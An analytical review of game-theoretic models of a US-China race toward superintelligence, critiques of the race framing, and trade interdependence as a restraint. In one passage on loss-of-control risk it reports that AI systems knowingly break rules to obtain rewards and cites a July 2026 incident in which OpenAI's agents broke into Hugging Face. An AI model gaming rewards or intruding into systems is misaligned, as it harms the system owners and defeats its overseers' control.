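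When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and when the risk is high enough, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. This last result does not occur in RAND's matrix, where one country accelerating is enough to cause the full harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader can reduce it by pausing alone.

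They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a player can build up a lead before its rival sees it. This is compatible with the result of Armstrong and colleagues, who model a single choice in which a team is tempted to cut corners if it knows its rival is close. When the players act over time, a player that knows what its rival is doing can respond to cheating before it succeeds.

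High risk does not always lead developers to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes a variant of its model in which a system stays dangerous after its developer stops improving it. In that variant, developers who already face a severe risk have little left to lose, so a risk that is high but no longer growing cannot stop the race.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In Root's first game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous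 AI to other actors. The threat of future punishment works only if a country will still be able to carry it out, and a wonder weapon or a first strike puts that in doubt.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions of people who favour racing but argue that those assumptions count against it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They describe three dangers a racing country would face. Its rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, developers might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army, including their own country's. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

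If these dangers are serious, each country would rather nobody built superintelligence than try to build it first, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, the printed table gives 2 to the country that cooperates and 0 to the one that races, which would make cooperation the better choice for each country whatever its rival does. These two numbers must be reversed, since swapping them produces the trust dilemma that the text describes. With the corrected numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections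 could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

Calling the race a trust dilemma does not settle how much trust it takes. The RAND example, a game of the same type, required 80 percent confidence. Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples also requires a lot of trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

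Inspections would have to provide that confidence. Katzke and Futerman accept Vaynman and Volpe's point that inspectors can hardly tell military AI from civilian AI, but they think superintelligence would be easier to check, because it is not yet in use throughout the economy and a project to build it would need enormous, visible data centres. This is probably the weakest part of their case, because the companies closest to superintelligence are trying to reach it by improving the general models they sell. An inspector could therefore see the same building and the same chips whether or not a company was keeping to an agreement.

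### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The August 2026 post derives the point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Let W be a country's gain from winning with its AI under control, D its loss from a catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner loses control. If neither country builds superintelligence, each gets 0.

Suppose the rival holds back. A country that builds gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. Building beats holding back if this is more than 0, that is, if (1 − q)W > qD. Moving the terms with q to one side gives W > q(W + D), and therefore:

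q < W/(W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a trust dilemma above it. If the harm from a catastrophe (D) equals the benefit of winning (W), the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, if D is nine times W, and to 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". That is true only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If they think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as victory is good, a mutual pause would be stable by their own estimates.

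The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because the threshold depends only on what a country would do if its rival held back, and in that case it cannot lose. Fear of losing, the usual reason for racing, does affect how much trust is needed. With D nine times W and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a country should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. That assumes, as the post does, that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62 percent.

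The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the post, the winner gains only what it takes from the loser. A leader who also expected superintelligence to cure diseases would have a larger W, and a commenter pointed out that some people hope it will save them from dying of old age. Doubling W in the nine-to-one case raises the threshold from 10 to 18 percent.

### Why the laggard may race while the leader pauses

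RAND's matrix and the post both treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes one the leader and the other the laggard. Each can race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage". If the winner takes all, that advantage is 1 and losing is worth nothing. In a catastrophe, both countries lose C, which can be much larger than 1. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while one that paused never does. But pausing while the rival races lowers a country's chance of winning.

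Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", depending on the capability gap, how uncertain the technology is, and C. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty. In the last column, the leader's advantage is large enough that it wins 88 percent of the time if both countries make the same choice.

| World | What the countries do | Equal countries | One country well ahead |
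|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The Subversion world is the new one. An example is C = 2 with one country well ahead. If both pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.12 to it. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent. The risk of catastrophe reduces the average value of a win to 0.55, but racing is still worth 0.21 to the laggard, so it races. The leader still does better to pause, with a payoff of 0.51 against 0.45 for racing, because it will probably win anyway and racing would mostly add risk to its own victory.

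If China is the laggard, this result complicates the argument for a large American lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that such a lead would allow the United States to slow down for safety. In this model, a larger lead does make the leader more willing to pause, but it makes the laggard less willing. Two equal countries that trust each other will both pause if C is 1.6, while a country well behind will join a pause only if C is above 3.6. Chip controls that widened the gap could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

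Other research partly supports the idea of a reckless laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Strong hostility is therefore part of what makes a laggard reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that whether people playing an AI race game chose unsafe development depended on their position in the race and how their opponent had behaved. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. This is some of the only behavioural evidence on the question, though governments may behave differently from people in an experiment.

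Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent as a reasonable figure for the risk of catastrophes in general, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent. If the risk were 5 percent, the laggard in the example would join a pause only if C were above 5.9.

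The model's "pause" is also milder than the word suggests. When both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. This is closer to careful development that always works than to the ban on superintelligence that some supporters of a pause want. If careful development were also risky, or so slow that leaders gave up on the benefits, pausing would be less attractive than the model implies.

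### What the results depend on

In all of these models, each player has a single set of preferences and wants one prize, and speed adds a danger that both players share. The models can show whether two such players would race, but not whether the United States and China fit this description.

Most of the models also assume that both sides see the same level of danger. If they don't, one government that takes the danger lightly is enough to cause a race. In the RAND example, if Washington thinks c is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 2, and each knows the other's view, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to accelerate too.

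Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. Little of this evidence concerns the Chinese government. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has since dismissed such fears.

A third common assumption is that the prize arrives suddenly and the winner keeps most of it. If the country that came second got 8 instead of 2 in the RAND example, the temptation would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and even a c of 1 would make mutual restraint stable. If coming second were better than coming first, perhaps because the follower could copy cheaply and avoid the leader's mistakes, neither country would accelerate, whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their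 model. They also note that the model combines the gains from developing AGI with the gains from using it, although the United States may care more about developing it and China about using it.

None of the models estimates its payoffs from data on the two countries. Abraham and colleagues reasonably call theirs "mathematically neutral", but its policy conclusion reverses between c = 1 and c = 2, and nobody knows how to measure c. Researchers also cannot infer the payoffs from the fact that countries are racing, because two countries might race either in a prisoner's dilemma or in a coordination game where they distrust each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies in a large enough market will race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The two games predict different behaviour only if one country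 convincingly holds back. The other would then keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but would slow down too in a coordination game.

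## The case that the race model is the wrong description

Many critics say that the race model does not fit the United States and China, and they often combine several objections. According to HSToday, Justin Sherman argued in an essay for the think tank New America that the "arms race" frame is wrong because "AI" covers very different technologies, and that the frame is also dangerous for American policymaking. These objections need different evidence, since a frame can be both accurate and dangerous.

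Critics make three main claims. One is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to have an arms race over. Another is that the two countries are in several contests and each leads in some, so there is no single race to win. The last is that governments cause harm by acting as if they were in a race.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Paul Scharre of CNAS, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, objects that AI is not a weapon. He compares it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, which economists call general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, list three features of such a technology: it keeps improving, it spreads into many uses, and most of its benefits come only after people change other technologies to fit it. For example, factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large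 gains came later, when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

If AI is like this, counting weapons is a poor way to judge who is ahead. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget, and he prefers the term "adoption competition". James Lewis of CEPA sees mostly private companies competing for customers, and thinks revenue and market share are the best measures of success. He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. Pascal and Hwang pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) that machine learning covers everything from recognizing objects in pictures to composing symphonies, so it is unclear what it would mean for a country to win at it.

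Pascal and Hwang also expected AI to improve existing weapons only gradually "for the foreseeable future". That forecast has not held up well, because software that is not itself a weapon can make an army much more effective. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how the Pentagon used its Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to prepare its attack on Iran in February 2026. The system helped planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In an earlier test, 20 people using it matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

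General-purpose technologies have also changed which countries could conquer others, as Scharre's own figures show. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, and grew by 7 percent in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Describing AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon will therefore not reassure a Chinese official who knows this history.

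This reply refutes the argument that a country can safely fall behind in AI because AI is not a weapon. It does not justify the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since most of what the two countries are building is not arms. But the race model does not require AI to be a weapon. Two countries could race to develop a general-purpose technology if the first to have it gained enough, so the size of that gain matters more than whether AI is a weapon.

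### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that being first matters less than most people assume. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. The usual theory of how technology makes countries powerful, which focuses on "leading sectors", is that a country overtakes its rivals by inventing the important new products and dominating the new industries. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse". To spread one, a country needs a large number of competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones, so Ding pays particular attention to how each country trains its engineers.

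Ding's case from the late nineteenth century compares the United States with Germany. German scientists made celebrated discoveries and German companies dominated the new chemical industry, so on the leading-sector theory Germany should have become the most productive large economy. The United States did instead, overtaking Britain. American manufacturers had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and had applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book in which several scholars discuss this case and others, along with his reply.

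Ding and Dafoe find something similar in military history. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak to build on this lead. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Britain, with its stronger industry, could use electricity throughout its forces, from radio to aiming naval guns. These changes took decades, and part of the military benefit was indirect, because electrified factories could produce more.

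If AI spreads in the same way, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter little over twenty years. Ding therefore thinks American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China. He calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who add to the supply of AI engineers in the United States. He still considers the United States better placed than China to spread AI, and ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his finding that China is worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest.

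Two reviewers in Drezner and colleagues question how useful Ding's theory is to a government today. Daniel Drezner complains that people can identify a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, and that its effects take too long for politicians to plan around. David Kang doubts one of Ding's other cases, Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but spread computers through its economy more slowly than the United States did. Kang thinks Japan was too small to catch up, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding answers that efficiency matters as well as size, and that even on size Japan came closer than China has. Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of the American economy in the early 1990s, and China's is now about 65 percent.

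Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a question that matters more for the race model, which is whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. Electricity took a long time to spread, partly because people had to train as engineers and redesign factories. An AI that could do an engineer's work would remove much of that delay, so the country that invented it might also be the first to use it everywhere. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because no earlier technology could do the redesigning itself. His theory is therefore a strong argument against expecting a decisive lead from AI that people have to fit into their work, but a much weaker one against Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI takes over research.

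Ding also writes that the United States is well placed to win "the AI diffusion race". He still sees two countries competing for power through AI, but with a different goal and over a much longer period.

### Several contests with different leaders

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation, spoke of "many different competitions" in AI, including those over researchers, business uses, emerging markets and military power. Jackson describes a "pentathlon" of five races: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world's AI ecosystem, and to manage large-scale risks from AI. (The last is an odd sort of race, since both countries lose if either causes a large enough disaster.)

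Chinese companies often compete where their American rivals are weaker. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes their efforts to get more out of each chip, to win users abroad by giving models away, and to build AI into cars, phones and robots. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. The table shows roughly who leads in each contest.

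| Contest | Who seems to be ahead | Why the lead could change |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced models | United States, by months | Developers release better models several times a year |
| Chips and computing power | United States, by a wide margin | China is building its own chip industry |
| Open-weight models that others build on | China | Users can switch to another model at little cost |
| AI in cars, phones and robots | China in many areas | American companies such as Waymo and Tesla are strong in self-driving |
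| Use across the economy | Disputed | Adoption takes years and is hard to measure |
| International technical standards | Neither clearly | Governments and companies keep revising them |
| Military use | United States, judging by recent wars | Opponents adapt, and China has not fought a comparable war |

None of these contests has an obvious end. Arbel and Tokson argue that even in military AI, a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or forcing it into submission by threatening annihilation. They think officials who mean this should say so, because "winning the race" sounds much milder. Aschenbrenner does say roughly what he has in mind, which is to offer China a deal once it can no longer win, but the White House's AI plan refers to winning without describing what would happen to China afterwards.

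Defenders of the race model can reply that several contests may add up to one rivalry. Chips help a country train better models, which help its armed forces and its exporters, so a lead in one contest can carry over into the next. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a technological race turning into a "broader systemic contest" that tests the two countries' governments and economies. Späth goes further. He thinks AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, with models, compute and talent helping to decide which of them dominates the world. The subtitle of his analysis, "The Race That Isn't One", refers to most other countries, which he says are not in the race because they can get good enough AI without building the most advanced models.

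Späth does not fully explain why being first would be decisive. He observes that open-weight models keep catching up with the best models within months, so smaller countries can wait without falling far behind. China could benefit from the same pattern, and Chinese companies make many of the open-weight models.

The reply shows that the contests belong to one rivalry, but a rivalry need not be a race. The Americans and Soviets competed in missiles, spaceflight, foreign aid and chess, and people reasonably called all of this one Cold War. Only some parts, such as the race to the Moon, had a finish line. Jackson's pentathlon also has no points table for adding up the events, as a real pentathlon does. Nobody knows how many months' lead in models would make up for being behind in robots. "Strategic competition" is a better description than "race".

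If superintelligence could design better chips, run factories and break into an enemy's networks, the race to build it might decide all the other contests. The argument that there are several contests therefore depends, as Ding's theory does, on AI not becoming that powerful too suddenly for the other country to catch up.

### How belief in a race could create one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of being in one. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced goals and the companies' competition for a small number of researchers. But they warned that either the talk or a real race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation.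 Scharre went further in *Foreign Affairs* (2019), arguing that belief in a race endangered a country more than falling behind did.

Belief in a race could create one through the security dilemma. If Washington speeds up because it wrongly thinks Beijing is racing, Beijing sees only the new data centres and tighter chip controls, and its response gives Washington the evidence it lacked at the start. Verity Harding, who used to run global policy at the AI company DeepMind, says that leaders who believe in a race with an unknown finish line will follow one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). Like the White House, she compares AI to the space race, but her reason is that diplomacy turned that rivalry into one with agreed rules.

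There is some evidence that belief in a race affects decisions about safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said while ordering the military to adopt AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Critics had feared this trade-off. Arbel and Tokson add that a race gives companies an excuse to put off safety work.

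It is less clear that talk of a race has changed what China does. American language makes little difference if Beijing would have built AI just as quickly anyway. Beijing probably pays more attention to Washington's actions than to its words. The chip controls would look the same to China if American officials said "strategic competition" instead of "race", so changing the vocabulary alone would do little to break the cycle. The American government has not always acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues note that it decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They still worry that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold.

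### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three risks: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. A supporter of racing would answer that an American slowdown makes a Chinese victory more likely, which is true if China will race whatever the United States does. But if China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues believe, the United States could provoke a race that it then loses.

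A race could lead to war partly by leaving less time for decisions. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and a country that feared falling behind might be tempted to automate its own launch decisions. Leaders would also find it harder to judge who was stronger. A government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems, and both sides might expect to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Paul Triolo gives a similar warning about Taiwan in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review.

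The risk of losing control is new, because no earlier arms race involved weapons that might pursue goals of their own. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but that the winner of this one may be AI itself. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good results, which shows them what a system does but not why. Rendall and colleagues report that systems already break rules knowingly to get a reward, and cite investigations of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A race would leave less time to solve such problems. It would also make the two countries less willing to share safety research, and the least careful developer could cause a disaster for everyone.

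Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in Kreps and colleagues, arguing that developing AGI faster could make relations between the two countries more stable. If the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when neither side knows how close the other is, there is reason to get through it quickly. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of war, provided both governments can tell when the uncertainty is over. It does not help with the risk of losing control of AI, because safety researchers would have even less time.

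These dangers do not show that the race model is false. Two countries can be in a race that is terrible for both, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that avoided the word "race" would still be in it. Anyone who says that belief in a race can create one has to accept that the model may become accurate. The claim that the model does harm is a strong argument about what governments should do, which is how Katzke and Futerman use it.

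The claim that a race is harmful is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to electricity. Nobody feared that electricity would escape human control, so a critic who expects AI to spread slowly and harmlessly through the economy has little reason to warn that a race could end in human extinction. Critics can still hold both views by making the warning conditional. They can argue that countries would gain little from racing if AI remains an ordinary technology, and that AI may be impossible to control if it becomes superintelligent. This argument is weakest if AI gives its owner a large military advantage and stays under control, because a government might then gain from being first.

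Rendall and colleagues recommend that each country share what it learns about keeping AI under control, whether or not the two are racing, because neither government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized people from using nuclear weapons, while the two countries were aiming those weapons at each other.

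## The case that economic interdependence restrains the rivalry

The United States and China traded about $415 billion in goods in 2025, even after a year of tariffs and export bans. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, bought very little from each other, so neither lost much by treating the other as an enemy. American AI also depends on Chinese metals and Chinese-born researchers, and Chinese AI depends on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Some people conclude that both governments have too much to lose to push the rivalry very far.

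Trade could keep the United States and China from going to war, from cutting off each other's supplies, or from building AI as fast as they can. Most of the research is about war, while the 2025 confrontation over rare earths and chips is mainly evidence about supplies. Neither provides much direct evidence about how trade affects the pace of AI development.

### How trade is supposed to restrain governments

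Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the argument its best-known form in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguished between sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it can adjust to a cutoff, and vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted. A carmaker that buys all its magnets from China is sensitive to an export ban, but it is vulnerable only if it can't find other magnets at a bearable price. Keohane and Nye also thought that close economic ties made military force less useful, because companies and agencies deal with each other across borders on many issues at once. According to Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), liberal scholars in this tradition stress that dependence is usually mutual.

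The simplest reason for restraint is that a country that starts a war or an embargo loses imports and its companies' sales abroad. Those companies also have an interest in preventing a break in trade. Nvidia earned about 13 percent of its revenue in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Donald Trump to let it keep selling there.

Trade may also help governments learn how determined their rivals are. Anyone can make a threat, but an embargo hurts the country that imposes it, so a government that imposes one anyway shows that it cares about the dispute. Two countries with many economic ties can therefore test each other's resolve without using force.

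### The statistical evidence

John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries over several decades and measured how much each pair traded relative to the size of their economies. Pairs that traded more were less likely to have a militarized dispute, ranging from a threat of force to a war. Katherine Barbieri found no such benefit. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) traces the disagreement mainly to how the researchers measured dependence.

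Barbieri started with each country's trade share, the part of its total trade that it does with the other. If these shares are s₁ and s₂, then:

- Salience = √(s₁ × s₂), which is high when the relationship matters to both countries.
- Symmetry = 1 − |s₁ − s₂|, which is high when they depend on each other equally.
- Interdependence = salience × symmetry.

In 2017 China accounted for about 16 percent of American goods trade, and the United States for about 14 percent of China's. These shares give a salience of 0.15, a symmetry of 0.98 and an interdependence of just under 0.15. In Barbieri's data, symmetry lowered the risk of conflict, but salience and interdependence raised it in several versions of the test.

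The two measures can rank the same pair very differently. Two poor neighbours that trade little, but mostly with each other, score high on Barbieri's measure and low on Oneal and Russett's. Such neighbours may also have borders to fight over, which could make trade look dangerous when it isn't. Trade could also look more protective than it is, because companies avoid investing where they expect a war, and peace may therefore cause trade as well as the reverse.

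Morelli and Sonno tried a third measure, the share of two countries' total imports that came from each other. Pairs that depended more on each other had fewer disputes, which supports Oneal and Russett. But the effect weakened with distance, and the United States and China are separated by the Pacific. Other researchers they review found that trade reduces conflict mainly between highly developed countries, or that its effect changes or disappears depending on whether the countries are democracies. Another researcher linked peace to low trade barriers and a small state-owned sector, neither of which describes the United States and China in 2026. On average, the evidence probably favours the liberal view, but it is a weak guide to relations between the United States and China.

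### Britain and Germany in 1914

The First World War is the usual counterexample. Britain and Germany fought for more than four years even though, according to John Maynard Keynes, Britain had sold more to Germany before the war than to any country except India, and had bought more from it than from any except the United States.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in 2012 that the First World War began in the east, among powers with weaker economic ties, and that alliances then drew in Britain, France and Germany. Those three had settled several earlier crises without fighting. This is a good defence of the theory but not a very comforting one, since a conflict over Taiwan could also draw the United States into a war with China that neither country had wanted.

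The war also showed how a country could use another's dependence against it. Germany made explosives from nitrates, which it imported mostly from Chile, and the British naval blockade stopped the shipments. Ding and Dafoe use nitrates as an example of a good that is strategic because it has few suppliers and few substitutes. But German chemists had recently learned to make a substitute, ammonia, from nitrogen in the air, and the government expanded production fast enough to keep the army supplied.

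### Copeland's theory of expected trade

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) explains why the same amount of trade might accompany peace in one decade and war in another. He argues that leaders care about the trade they expect in the future. A dependent country that expects to keep buying what it needs has a strong reason to stay at peace. If it expects its supplier to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

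Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets that July and in effect ended the sales. The Japanese navy had oil for perhaps two years, and Japan's leaders chose to seize the oilfields of Southeast Asia before it ran out. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) uses the Second World War to make the related argument that a strong state may try to hold back a weaker one whose growth it fears, and that the weaker state may then prefer war even if it is rising.

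The parallel with the chip controls is worrying because Chinese leaders already describe them as containment. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But advanced AI chips are less essential than oil was, since China's factories and armed forces can operate without them. A working chip industry is also harder to seize than an oilfield, because Taiwan's factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers to keep running.

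Copeland tested his theory on 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and judged that economic ties mattered in about 30 of them. His theory fitted almost all of those, while the realist view that dependence makes states insecure fitted about a third and the liberal view about a tenth. Morelli and Sonno object that this test is unfair to the liberal view because, if trade prevents wars, Copeland's list leaves out most of the crises that trade prevented.

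Gartzke objects instead that the theory is less new than it looks. A country that fears losing trade is already thinking about the future, so he sees little value in distinguishing past trade from expected trade. He may be right about the theory's originality, but the distinction still matters in practice, because people who cite last year's trade figures as evidence that the two countries won't break apart are not measuring expected trade.

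### Adding trade to the RAND game

RAND's model of a race to AGI does not include trade, but trade is easy to add. The extension below is illustrative and does not come from the RAND paper.

In the original game, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), because it is more likely to be first, and bears a cost c from the added danger. Suppose that accelerating also ends trade worth t to each country. That trade might have ended anyway, for instance because of a dispute over Taiwan, so let q be the probability that it would have continued if both countries had held back. The expected loss is then q × t. Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back when:

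c + qt > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the right-hand side is 1.6. Let c and t both be 1. Country 1's payoffs when Country 2 holds back are:

| What Country 1 does | Trade likely to continue (q = 0.8) | Trade likely to end anyway (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Accelerates | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The trade is worth the same in both columns, but it restrains Country 1 only in the first. The two choices are equally good when q is 0.6. A government that wants its rival to hold back therefore has a reason to persuade the rival that trade will last, but this is hard to do while announcing new export controls.

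Trade helps less than it appears to from the table. If Country 2 accelerates, the trade is lost whatever Country 1 does, and Country 1 does better to accelerate as well (a payoff of 5 rather than 3.4). Trade has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but Country 1 should hold back only if it is at least 89 percent sure that Country 2 will do the same.

The assumption that accelerating ends trade is also doubtful. American and Chinese companies have spent heavily on AI for years, and neither government has stopped the soybean trade over it. If accelerating only lowers the chance that trade continues from 80 to 70 percent, the expected loss is 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the total loss of 1.1 is too small to outweigh the temptation. Trade would slow AI development only if each government believed that the other would cut it off for moving too fast. Neither has made that threat, and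 they have mostly used cutoffs to answer tariffs and other cutoffs.

### When a tie becomes a lever

Keohane and Nye expected the imbalances in global networks to shrink as countries formed new connections. Farrell and Newman argue that many networks become more centralized instead. A bank gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, and a chip designer gains most by using the factory with the most experience. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them for political ends.

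A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States could collect information from the internet companies on its territory, but it had no legal means to order them to cut other countries off. In finance it could do both, and with its allies it could exclude a country's banks from the main international messaging system.

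The chip controls work on the same principle. Because a Taiwanese manufacturer uses American chipmaking machines, the Commerce Department has some control over whom it may supply. China has since created similar powers, with an export control law in 2020 and detailed rules on goods with military uses in 2024. Companies that apply for its rare-earth licences must state who will use the material and for what, which gives Chinese officials information about foreign supply chains as well as control over them.

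Not every import gives the seller this kind of power. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that a buyer can usually find another. Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because the target starts looking for ways around it, as China did after the ZTE ban. Farrell and Newman argue that the ties liberals expected to keep the peace can also be used as weapons, and that each such use gives the other side a reason to cut them.

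### Who depends on whom in AI

The supply ties in AI run in both directions and often through third countries.

| Tie | Who depends on whom | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | China on the United States | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was about 95 percent before the controls, by its own account |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Both, on Taiwan | About 90 percent of world production in the early 2020s |
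| Machines that print the finest circuits | Chipmakers everywhere, on the Netherlands | ASML is the only maker, and cannot sell them to China |
| Rare earths | The United States on China | 61 percent of mining and 91 percent of refining in 2024 |
| Gallium, used in some chips and radars | The United States on China | 99 percent of primary production |
| Researchers | The United States on China | 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had a first degree from China |
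| Joint papers on AI safety | Each on the other | China has supplied the most foreign co-authors of American researchers since 2017 |
| Open-weight models | Some American companies on China | 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, against 16 percent for American models |

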